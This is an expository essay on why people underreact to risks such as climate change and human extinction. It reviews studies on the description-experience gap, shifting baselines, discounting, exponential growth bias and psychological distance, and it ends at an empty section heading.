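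Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British and 855 American adults to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as judging extinction "uniquely bad".

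| Version of the question | British adults | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the lost future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, but their answer is not a sign of numbing. Anyone who counts each present death equally will judge the loss of 80 percent of humanity worse than the loss of the remaining 20. Most participants were leaving out future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put humanity's potential at 10¹⁶ future lives or more, over a million for each person now alive. Whether those lives should count is disputed, and someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody can consistently give the majority answer. When Schubert and colleagues asked another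 group of Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

The reminder asked people to consider the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. It roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had probably not thought about the lost future. However, some may have guessed what the researchers wanted, and at least half still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Describing a happy future had a larger effect, but it also meant that extinction would destroy something more valuable.

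The researchers designed the zebra and sterility versions to reduce sympathy for the immediate victims. Both versions raised the British share, although the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. If their explanation is right, people overlook the lost future partly because they feel strongly about those who would die, which is nearly the opposite of psychic numbing.

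People can judge that extinction would be very bad without being alarmed about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 percent. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 400 million expected deaths. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind issues including homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

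In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of human extinction easier to grasp. They first asked half of the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but made no significant difference to how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. However, the surrounding questions may matter more than that explanation allows. Participants who had not made the city comparison leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while the untrained group in a separate experiment on teaching expected value leaned towards the everyday issues.

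## Learning about rare disasters from experience and from statistics

Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people who answer survey questions about it can rely only on what they have heard or read. For floods, car crashes and the side effects of medicines, they can also draw on their own experience. Psychologists call a choice based on stated outcomes and probabilities a decision from description, as when a parent reads a leaflet about a vaccine. In a decision from experience, a person has met the outcomes one by one without being told the odds, as when someone crosses the same busy street every morning.

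Weber used the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to illustrate how learning from experience can differ from learning from statistics. Parents who look up its side effects learn that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. A growing number of these parents decide against the vaccine. Doctors know the same figures but also remember thousands of children who were fine. Weber accepted that doctors also consider public health, so their memories may explain only part of the disagreement.

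The argument about global warming was similar. People in many regions have not yet noticed serious harm from a warmer climate, so they will be calm if their feelings depend on experience. But in the vaccine example, people who had only statistics were more worried than those with experience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that statistics don't worry people.

### Experiments with cards and buttons

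Weber, Shafir and Blais compared decisions from experience with decisions from statistics in two experiments published in 2004, which Weber summarised in the paper on global warming. Participants chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck was worth $9. In the other, 45 cards were worth $10 and five were worth nothing, so both decks paid $9 a card on average. Some participants turned over cards from both decks, replacing each one, until they knew which deck they preferred. Of these, 24 percent chose the sure $9, compared with 72 percent of the participants who saw pie charts of the odds instead. The worthless cards apparently influenced people less when they had drawn them rarely or never than when they saw them as a slice of a chart.

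A rare prize also had less influence on people who had sampled the cards than on those who had seen the chart. When the choice was between a sure $1 and a 10 percent chance of $10, 68 percent took the sure dollar after sampling and 40 percent after seeing the chart. However, rare events cannot be the whole explanation, because the groups also differed when neither outcome was rare. When the choice was between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2, 58 percent took the sure dollar after sampling and 24 percent after seeing the chart.

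Disasters are losses, and *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar experiment that included losses, with 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds. The others sampled the outcomes by clicking on two unmarked buttons as often as they liked, then made a choice that counted.

| Choice (in points) | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
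|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

Taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points is like going without insurance. Twice as many students took that chance after sampling the outcomes as after reading the odds. Across six such problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes less weight when they learn about them from experience. This difference is called the description–experience gap. The stakes were tiny, since losing 32 points cost a student 64 cents.

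Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, but much smaller when both were risky, nearly disappearing on one measure. A household that buys full flood insurance exchanges a risk for a certain cost, so the larger figure may apply. A country that cuts its emissions still faces some warming, so it is choosing between two risks, and the laboratory evidence of a gap is weak for such choices.

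### Missed events

The largest cause of the gap is that people often stop sampling before they have seen every possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues found that in studies that let participants sample as much as they liked, participants typically drew about 20 times in total. In 36 percent of trials, they missed at least one possible outcome.

Suppose that a river floods its valley in one year out of 100 on average, and that each year is independent of the last. The chance that someone who lives there for 50 years never sees a flood is:

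0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Among people who each live for 50 years in a different valley with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, about 61 percent would see no floods. The other 39 percent would see at least one in 50 years, which is at least twice the true rate. The average across many valleys would be the correct 1 percent a year, even though most people would have seen too few floods. A person would have to live in one of these valleys for about 300 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one flood.

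The same thing happened in the Israeli experiment, where 78 percent of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This affected the students' choices. Of the 25 who sampled the 10 percent chance of losing 32 points, 12 saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13.

Outside the laboratory, people can also learn from other people's experience. A resident who has never seen the river flood may have a grandmother who did, and television shows floods in hundreds of other valleys. Never having encountered a disaster should therefore better explain why people are calm about dangers that are rare everywhere than why they are calm about dangers that are rare only in any one place.

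### Recent events

Even people who have met a rare event may give it too little weight if it happened long ago. A simple learning rule, of the kind that Weber had in mind, is:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the learning rate of 0.2 is illustrative. Suppose the true chance of the event is 5 percent on each draw. When the event happens, the estimate ends up 0.20 higher than it would have been after a quiet draw. Each later quiet draw removes a fifth of what remains of that increase, so after seven of them the event adds only about 0.04 (0.2 × 0.8⁷). Someone who had almost forgotten the danger would put the chance at around 20 percent just after the event, four times too high, and below 5 percent after seven quiet draws.

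Under this rule, a person's estimate of a rare event's probability is correct on average over a long period, because the weights that an event receives over time (0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on) add up to 1. But the estimate is below 5 percent about two-thirds of the time. Weber wrote that rare events receive less weight than their probability warrants "on average", and more than they deserve just after they happen. Here, "most of the time" would be more accurate than "on average". The underweighting still matters for behaviour, because many precautions are all or nothing. A person who bought insurance only when the estimate was at least 5 percent would be uninsured about two-thirds of the time.

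How worry is spread across a country also depends on whether a disaster strikes everyone at once. If floods hit one valley at a time, the rule implies that a few people would be very worried and most would be too calm. After a pandemic or a national power failure, nearly everyone would be too worried for a while.

The evidence that people give more weight to recent outcomes is mixed. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's sample in half and found that the later half predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the earlier half. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that recent outcomes mattered more, nine found no difference and two found the opposite. When they reanalysed the raw data, recent outcomes mattered more if participants had chosen when to stop sampling, but not if they had to draw a fixed number of times. Perhaps people stop when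 they see an outcome that settles their choice, which would make the last few draws look influential even if nobody had forgotten the earlier ones. People can't choose when to stop experiencing the weather, so the fixed samples are probably the better comparison, and they give little reason to think that a flood counts for less as the memory of it gets older.

Giving recent events more weight helps people keep up when the odds are changing, so it is not necessarily a mistake either. But it may also let them get used to a worsening climate.

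These experiments are also hard to apply to slow, statistical hazards because a player who turns over a worthless card knows which deck it came from, whereas someone who lives through a heatwave cannot tell whether it would have happened in a cooler climate. Weber pointed out that even a serious hurricane would raise concern about global warming only if the public thought that warming had caused it. Without that belief, people could experience the harm repeatedly without learning anything about the hazard.

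### What sampling leaves unexplained

The gap might have more to do with statistics than psychology if people with small samples are not seeing the rare events. People who never drew the bad card may be responding sensibly to what they saw. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar made this objection in 2006, and Barron and Ursino (2013) describe it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

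Wulff and colleagues tested whether sampling error alone explains the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description. They looked at 3,681 trials in which people had, by luck or by design, seen outcomes about as often as the true probabilities implied, and a gap remained. Other researchers tried to remove sampling error by requiring large samples or by giving one group a description of exactly what another had drawn. They still found gaps of 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, averaging 14.8. Sampling error is therefore an important cause but probably not the only one.

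It is less clear what the other causes are. One suggestion is that people treat the same probability differently depending on how they learned it. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, the value of an option is:

value = *w*(*p*₁)*v*(*x*₁) + *w*(*p*₂)*v*(*x*₂) + …

Each *x* is a possible outcome, *p* is its probability, and *v* measures how good or bad it seems. The decision weight *w* measures how much the outcome affects the choice. When people read the odds, they usually choose as if *w* were larger than *p* for small probabilities and smaller than *p* for large ones. Analyses disagree about whether experience reverses this pattern, so that rare events count for too little even among people who have seen them as often as their probability predicts. When researchers estimated the weights that people attach to the frequencies they actually saw, 12 analyses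 found too little weight on rare events and 14 found too much. The safest conclusion is that people who learn from experience often *act* as if rare events were rarer than they are, largely because they have seen too few of them.

### Why statistics do not cause more alarm

If descriptions make people give rare events too much weight, the other half of the gap, then Weber's account has a serious problem. Most people learn about climate change from scientists and the news rather than from experience, so statistical warnings about unlikely disasters should frighten them more than the risk justifies, as the seizure figures seem to frighten some parents.

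Weber recognised that people who read the odds give small probabilities too much weight, and suggested that attention might be the reason. A person looking at a chart may spend about as long on the small slice as on the large one, which would lead them to weight the two more equally. At other times, people seem to ignore small risks altogether, as when they fail to buy subsidised flood insurance. Weber guessed that the emotional character of a hazard, meaning how much dread it arouses and how unknown it seems, determines which of these happens.

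If that were right, people would give too much weight to unlikely but frightening dangers and none to unlikely but dull ones. Weber offered this idea as a conjecture and cited Rottenstreich and Hsee's results as consistent with it. Those results support only part of it, because people still gave some weight to the dull risk of losing money. Flood insurance is not a clear example either, because people who live near a river can draw on years of their own experience, which may include no floods.

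The attention explanation is more promising. In the laboratory, the description is on the screen at the moment of choice, with little else to look at. A newspaper reader who learns that a disaster has a 1 percent chance may soon be thinking about something else. Laboratory results on description may therefore overstate how much weight people give to statistics they have to remember. Decision weights also summarize people's choices rather than their feelings, and someone can insure a house without worrying about it.

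Scientists expect warming to continue and to do damage, so much of the harm from climate change is likely. People who read the odds tend to give *large* probabilities too little weight. In the Israeli experiment, 72 percent of the students who read the odds preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4 points to a certain loss of 3. Deciding whether to pay now to avoid probable damage later is a similar choice, and reading the odds made the students more willing to gamble. Statistics could therefore leave people too calm about the likely effects of warming and too worried about a sudden collapse of the climate.

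Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Climate Risk Communication*, tested a climate version of these gambles. Participants could pay a $6 carbon tax now or take a 20 or 80 percent risk of paying $18 or $36 in 10 or 60 years. One group read about the options, and the other sampled them by clicking buttons, with a one-second wait for every year. Both groups gambled more when the probability was low, but the difference was larger among people who had sampled. This is consistent with the idea that description makes low and high probabilities seem more alike.

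People who read about the options also gambled more when the tax was smaller or further away, but people who sampled them did not. Participants earned interest while they waited, so the effect of delay is not good evidence of short-sightedness. With the smaller tax, the interest cut what they would owe from $11.91 after 10 years to $1.59 after 60. A 60-year delay also lasted only a minute, so the experiment could not show how people respond to living with a danger for decades.

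Researchers have also used the gap in opposite ways to explain why climate scientists worry about warming. In a survey of experts by the economist William Nordhaus, published in 1994, estimates of the chance of damage from a rapid warming of 6°C by 2090 ranged from 0.3 percent, from economists, to 95 percent, from climate scientists. Dutt and Gonzalez attribute the higher estimates to climate scientists' exposure to descriptions in the form of models, and the lower ones to economists' reliance on everyday experience. Weber thought that climate scientists were worried partly because they had more direct experience of the effects. Both could be true, but the explanation is hard to test if the same group can be treated as learning from either description or experience.

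### Warnings that follow safe experience

Many people receive a statistical warning only after years of doing the dangerous thing without harm. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied this situation with a game in which players pressed one of two buttons in each of 100 rounds. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky button nearly always paid 13 cents, but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the player $15. Some players were warned of these odds before they began, and others after 50 rounds. Those warned late were also told that the risk had been there from the start.

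A perfectly logical player would reach the same view of the risk whether the warning came early or late, because the order of the evidence does not change what it implies. Fifty safe rounds are very weak evidence against the warning, since a player facing a 1 in 1,000 risk each round would see fifty safe rounds 95 percent of the time (0.999⁵⁰). Yet in the second half of one experiment, players warned late chose the risky button 80 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those warned early. Both groups had the same information by then, because they had seen the results of both buttons in every round. When any loss came only at the end of the game, the figures were 71 and 46 percent.

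Part of the difference came from habit, since players tended to repeat their recent choices, but habit from the first half soon wore off. Barron and colleagues estimated that 70 to 90 percent of the overall difference arose because the late warning itself had less influence.

An early warning did not always work, however. In another version, players watched 50 rounds of outcomes before they began to choose. Those warned before watching chose the risky button 77 percent of the time, about as often as those warned afterwards. People who read a full description of both buttons and had no experience of either chose the risky one only about a quarter of the time. Seeing the risky button pay out evidently made it more attractive than reading that it would pay out.

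These results best answer the difficulty about description. Statistics may strongly influence people who have no other information, such as parents deciding about a first vaccination, but have much less influence on people with a long record of good outcomes. Most people had been driving and heating their homes for years before they heard about climate change, and someone who uses an AI system every day without harm is in a similar position when they hear a warning.

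The risky button paid about 11.5 cents a round on average, more than the safe one, so a player who cared only about expected winnings should have kept pressing it. The game therefore does not show that the players were wrong to ignore the warning. In most versions of the game, the researchers also excluded the few players who experienced the loss, because they were studying people whose experience had been safe.

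Cases from outside the laboratory fit the same pattern but could have other explanations. In 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest warning for cisapride, a drug for stomach problems, after reports of 61 incidents, including four deaths. Use then fell by 17 percent among new patients but rose by 2 percent among existing ones. Existing patients may have underestimated the danger because they had taken the drug safely. They may also have kept taking it because they knew it helped them, or because they reasonably concluded that they were less likely than new patients to react badly.

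That last inference does not work for climate change. Drivers who have never crashed have some evidence that they are careful, but they cannot tell whether exhaust gases warm the planet from never having noticed any harm, because the harm falls mostly on other people and comes later. Safe experience could still make driving feel safe, but the experiments did not test this kind of danger.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

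Weber expected the public to become more concerned about global warming eventually, because people would learn very effectively from growing personal evidence of the damage. But Weber worried that they might learn too late to act. People cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as human extinction.

*The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) defines decisions from experience as actions shaped by repeated feedback. A fatal accident ends feedback for the victim, but other people can learn from it, whereas nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Anyone looking back over the past 50 years would therefore see no extinction, whether its probability had been 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 each year.

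Learning from recent events works differently for a catastrophe that can happen only once. With floods, people's estimates are too low most of the time and too high just after a flood, and the two errors cancel out in the long run. After a once-only catastrophe, nobody is left to overestimate the risk, so the low estimates are never offset. If each quiet year cuts a person's estimate by a fifth, an estimate of 5 percent a year falls to about 0.5 percent after ten quiet years (0.05 × 0.8¹⁰) and keeps falling towards zero whatever the true risk. Smaller disasters and near misses might slow the fall, but only if people saw them as evidence about the larger danger.

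The median American's estimate of extinction risk in the survey by Coleman and colleagues cannot have come from personal experience. People must have based their estimates on arguments, stories or other dangers that seemed similar. They can learn about such a danger only from descriptions, and no later experience can show them whether they took it seriously enough.

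## Gradual change that people stop noticing

People experience a gradually warming climate every day, whereas nobody can learn about extinction from experience. But each year is so much like the ones before it that people may not notice the warming. Slowness is a separate problem from abstractness. Lake ice is concrete, yet people who skate on it may not notice that it forms less often than it did when they were children.

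### A trend within the noise

The UK has warmed by about 0.25°C per decade since the 1980s, according to the Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new ‘normal’ for the UK* (2026). That is 0.025°C a year, much less than the ordinary difference between one year and the next. The Met Office's *2025 is double record breaker* gives the national average temperature as 10.03°C in 2022, 9.97°C in 2023, 9.79°C in 2024 and 10.09°C in 2025. The 0.30°C rise in 2025 equalled 12 years of warming at the usual rate, and it followed two years of falling temperatures.

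If yearly temperatures vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4°C (an illustrative figure), any given year has only a 52 percent chance of being warmer than the year before. The chance rises to 67 percent when the comparison is with the year a decade earlier, and to 91 percent when it is with the year three decades earlier.

Statisticians can calculate how long a record they need to detect such a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, count a trend as real if the estimate is more than twice its standard error, and ask how many years of data would give a 90 percent chance of passing that test. Their formula is for monthly data. For yearly data it becomes:

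years needed ≈ (11.4 × *s* ÷ *b*)^(2/3)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the yearly swings and *b* is the warming per year. If *s* is 0.4°C and *b* is 0.025°C, detection takes about 32 years. If the warming were half as fast, it would take about 51. The formula also assumes that each year's swing is independent of the last. If warm periods persist, people can mistake them for a trend, and detection takes longer. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' examples, moderate persistence raised the time needed from 16 years to 23.

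These figures apply to someone with a thermometer and a complete record, but most people have only their memories. The Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* points out that temperatures fell for periods of 10 to 15 years even during the long-term warming in a global record that starts in 1850.

Some signs of warming are easier to notice than a rise in the average temperature. *State of the UK Climate in 2025* (Kendon, 2026) reports that Greater London had more than four times as many days above 30°C in 2016–2025 as in 1961–1990. Record warm years are another sign. In a stable climate, the hundredth year of a series has a 1 in 100 chance of being the warmest so far. The UK series begins in 1884, so chance alone should have produced about 0.2 records between 2001 and 2025, but there were six. However, people learn about national records from the news, so they encounter this evidence as a description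 rather than an experience.

### Baselines that move

People judge whether a summer is hot by comparing it with their idea of a normal summer, and that idea can change. Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, define the syndrome as a gradual change in what people accept as the normal condition of the natural environment because they lack experience, memory or knowledge of its past condition. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly proposed the concept after observing declines in commercial fish populations. In *The “Shifting Baseline Syndrome” Concept Can Apply to Ecosystem Process Rates*, Turner (2025) describes each generation of resource managers as having a different picture of what is natural.

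A society can lose its memory of earlier conditions without anyone forgetting them, as young people who never saw those conditions replace older people who did. Individuals may also adjust their own idea of what is normal. Even meteorologists use more than one baseline. The decade to 2025 in the UK was 1.33°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average, but only 0.51°C warmer than the 1991–2020 average. Kendon calls the idea of "normal" awkward when the climate is changing.

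In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how quickly people's sense of normal weather changes. They collected 2.18 billion posts that Twitter users in the continental United States wrote between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to identify those about the weather. They compared places and times of year that had warmed or cooled by different amounts since the 1980s. If people judged the weather against the distant past, a cold week should have drawn as much comment after several cold years as after several ordinary ones.

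In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than in the 1980s drew extra comment at first, but stopped doing so once the same place had been that cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even faster, although this estimate was less precise and came only from humid places. The pattern suggested that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

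A baseline this short would hide steady warming almost completely. If people compared each year with a simple average of the weather two to eight years before, the middle of their baseline would be five years old. At the British rate of 0.025°C a year, the average year would seem about 0.13°C warmer than normal. Fifty years later the country would be 1.25°C warmer, but the average year would still seem only 0.13°C warmer. Moore and colleagues applied their own baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. Although the country became much hotter over the century, an average of 26 percent of years would have seemed cooler than expected.

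### What silence online can show

Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop remarking on unusual temperatures because they have adapted to them. They used software that counts positive and negative language to measure the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Uncomfortable heat and cold made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. Moore told Mongabay that people may be worse off even if they are not talking about the temperatures (*Study finds people quickly shrug off extreme weather as normal*, 2019).

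The results are good evidence that people find temperatures less newsworthy as they become familiar, but weak evidence about worry. People post about the weather when it surprises them, so someone who is convinced that the climate is changing may have stopped posting about hot summers because they expect them. The mood scores do not show whether people are worried, since a person can be irritable in the heat without worrying about its cause. The posts also covered less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different histories, not from tracking individuals as they got used to the weather.

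Moore and colleagues found that more people believed in climate change in counties where recent temperatures were high compared with the short baseline, but they called this analysis preliminary. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* describes a 2014 study in which political orientation and beliefs about global warming had more effect than actual temperatures on whether people blamed climate change for a warm winter. National polls are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people worry only about weather that seems abnormal. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change nearly doubled between 2011 and 2020, a period that includes all of the posts.

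The study also covered only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues thought people might be slower to get used to floods, storms and wildfires.

### A temperature graph or a yes-or-no record

If people overlook gradual change because it has no obvious turning point, a record with only two possible values might make it easier to see. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They recruited 799 Americans and analyzed data from 766. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. A later experiment used records from five real lakes, with 235 people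 in the analysis.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Saw temperatures | Saw freeze record | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town: impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| Fictional town: change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| Fictional town: change in freezing | 6.4 | 7.5 | 0.50 |
| Real lakes: impact of climate change | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.49 |
| Real lakes: change in temperature | 6.6 | 8.0 | 0.70 |
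| Real lakes: change in freezing | 6.3 | 8.0 | 0.82 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. People who saw only the freeze record thought the temperature had changed more than those who saw the temperatures themselves. The effects may have been larger for the real lakes partly because the researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which would favour the freeze graphs.

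Liu and colleagues proposed that a yes-or-no record creates an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, which analyzed 392 people, 73 percent of those shown a freeze record thought the pattern changed at a particular point, compared with 56 percent of those shown temperatures, although the underlying trend was steady in both. People who perceived such a point rated the impact of climate change higher (7.6 against 6.7), but those who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to perceive one.

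The researchers also built a statistical model that looks for a single break in a series, using Bayes' rule:

P(break in year *i* | data) ∝ P(data | break in year *i*) × P(break in year *i*)

The model tended to concentrate its probability on a few years when given a freeze record, and to spread it more evenly when given temperatures, because a small rise in temperature could be ordinary variation. The illusion may therefore come partly from the form of the data rather than from a flaw in human reasoning. But the model assumed that any change was sudden, and one that allowed for gradual change might not have produced the illusion.

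The freeze record may also have more impact partly because people associate a frozen lake with experiences such as skating. When the researchers relabelled "froze" and "did not freeze" as below and above 29°F, the emotional wording seemed to matter only when the trend was unclear. Failing to see the trend cannot explain the whole effect, because the freeze record still had more impact than a temperature graph with a trend line.

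Participants saw 80 years of data at once and gave their ratings straight away, whereas someone who lives beside a real lake sees one winter at a time and may come to think of open water as normal. The experiments also measured how large people thought the impact was, not whether they worried about it or would act to reduce it.

### Discounting delayed harm

People who notice a trend and expect it to cause damage may still care less about the damage because it is far off. Economists call this discounting. In exponential discounting, the value of a future cost falls by the same percentage for every year of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, it falls steeply at first and then more and more gradually. For a cost of size *A* after *t* years:

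exponential value today = *A* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

hyperbolic value today = *A* ÷ (1 + *kt*)

The constants *r* and *k* measure impatience. The table uses illustrative values of 0.05 for *r* and 0.25 for *k*.

| Delay before $100 of damage | Exponential value today | Hyperbolic value today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 1 year | $95 | $80 |
| 5 years | $78 | $44 |
| 6 years | $75 | $40 |
| 50 years | $8.72 | $7.41 |
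| 100 years | $0.76 | $3.85 |

Suppose paying $85 now would prevent $100 of damage a year later. The exponential discounter values that damage at $95 today and pays, while the hyperbolic discounter values it at $80 and refuses. If the payment is five years away and the damage six, the hyperbolic discounter values the payment at $38 and the damage at $40, and agrees to pay, but then refuses when the fifth year arrives. A public that discounted in this way might support a carbon tax that starts in five years and oppose one that starts now.

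Hyperbolic discounting is less useful for explaining indifference to the distant future. With these values, the hyperbolic discounter cares five times as much about damage a century away as the exponential discounter does. The exponential discounter's steady 5 percent rate is enough to make that damage count for almost nothing. Many of the people climate change will harm are also not yet born, and people may value others' futures differently from their own.

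Weber thought it reasonable to discount at a constant rate, such as a bank's interest rate, but accepted that the hyperbolic curve fits people's choices better. Weber objected that the curve mostly restates the phenomenon instead of explaining it. Researchers fit the curve to choices in which people are impatient about the present, so it cannot also explain that impatience. The objection is slightly too strong, because the curve does predict that people will go back on their plans. But it doesn't identify a cause. Possible causes include people picturing distant events more abstractly, or different parts of the brain handling immediate and delayed outcomes.

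Weber and Eric Johnson suggested that people deciding whether to wait for a benefit first think of reasons to have it now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. When experimenters asked people to start by listing reasons to wait, those people discounted the future much less. If such a simple prompt can change how much people discount the future, their choices do not reveal a fixed degree of concern for it.

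### Growth that looks slow at first

Some dangers grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, and people tend to underestimate how large they will become. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes Stango and Zinman's definition of exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

*Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a pond after 60 days. The pond is half covered on day 59. On day 50 the algae cover only about 0.1 percent of it, up from 0.05 percent the day before. Someone who expected them to keep spreading by 0.05 percent of the pond each day would predict that they'd cover 0.6 percent of it on day 60.

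Neither mathematical training nor knowing about the bias reliably prevents people from underestimating exponential growth. In an experiment described in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83 to 91 percent of participants who had to predict case numbers thought other people would underestimate them, yet participants still underestimated the numbers themselves. They did better when researchers described growth by how long cases took to double instead of by a daily percentage.

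Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people thought the coronavirus spread roughly linearly, and that correcting this error increased support for distancing. This is some evidence against the view that statistics don't move people without a vivid image, because the correction was about arithmetic. However, people were already afraid of the virus, and a similar correction might have less effect on how they respond to a danger they find dull.

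The bias applies only to hazards that speed up. British temperatures have risen fairly steadily since the 1980s, so a straight line would have predicted them well. Epidemics eventually slow down, so extending their early growth indefinitely would predict far too many cases. People could more easily underestimate sea level rise around the UK, which has sped up, though not necessarily exponentially. The sea has risen about 20 cm since 1901, and the Met Office reports that two-thirds of the rise came in the last three decades. Someone in the mid-1990s who expected the earlier average rate to continue would have predicted a rise of about 2 cm over those decades, but the actual rise was about 13 cm.

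## Psychological distance

People may discount delayed harm partly because they picture it differently from immediate harm. This idea is central to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. A construal is a mental picture, and its level is how abstract the picture is. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), they proposed that people picture near-future events in detail but reduce distant ones to a few general features that seem essential. For instance, people might think of "conducting a study" as entering this morning's data if the study is under way, but as advancing science if it is years off.

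The 2003 paper was mainly about time. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, set out the theory for four kinds of distance, all measured from the self, here and now. A heatwave could be close or distant in each of these ways:

| Kind of distance | Close heatwave | Distant heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Tomorrow | In 2080 |
| Spatial | In one's own town | On another continent |
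| Social | Harms people like oneself | Harms people who live very differently |
| Hypothetical | Almost certain | Very unlikely |

In *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) illustrate a concrete, or low-level, picture of a heatwave with the example of standing in a crowded bus, noticing the stale air and feeling the sweat run down one's body. An abstract, or high-level, picture might be "a threat to public health". Either is possible at any distance. A novelist can describe a bus ride in 2080 down to the smell, and a hospital manager can think of tomorrow's heatwave as a number of extra admissions. But according to the theory, people tend to picture distant things abstractly. Trope and Liberman thought people carry this habit too far. Details of an event usually become available only shortly beforehand, so people learn to think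 about distant events in general terms, and they keep doing so even when they have the details.

### How abstract pictures change what people weigh

The theory matters for decisions because an abstract picture and a concrete one can differ in appeal. Trope and Liberman contrast "helping another person" with the concrete version of the same act, such as handing a dollar to someone homeless on the New York subway late at night. They expected people to find the same act more attractive when it was further away, because they would be thinking of it as help. A simple way to write the prediction is:

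value of an option = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *C*

Here *A* is how good or bad the abstract picture seems, *C* is the same for the concrete picture, and the weight *w* rises with distance. Suppose someone thinks of a carbon tax abstractly as protecting future generations (+10) and concretely as higher fuel bills (−6). If the tax starts in ten years and *w* is 0.8, its value is 6.8. If it starts next month and *w* is 0.3, its value is −1.2, and the person opposes it.

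Hyperbolic discounting can also lead people to support a later tax but oppose an immediate one. But discounting alone always makes a future cost or benefit seem smaller, while under construal level theory it can also seem larger. Trope and Liberman expected cheating in an exam to seem worse from a distance, because the abstract description, "cheating", sounds worse than the concrete one, peeking at a neighbour's paper. By the same reasoning, a hazard could seem worse from a distance if it were more frightening in the abstract than in detail.

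Many researchers and campaigners have drawn a simpler lesson from the theory. They argue that people see climate change as distant, that this makes them less concerned or less willing to act, and that communicators can therefore increase action by making it seem closer. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

### Whether people see climate change as distant

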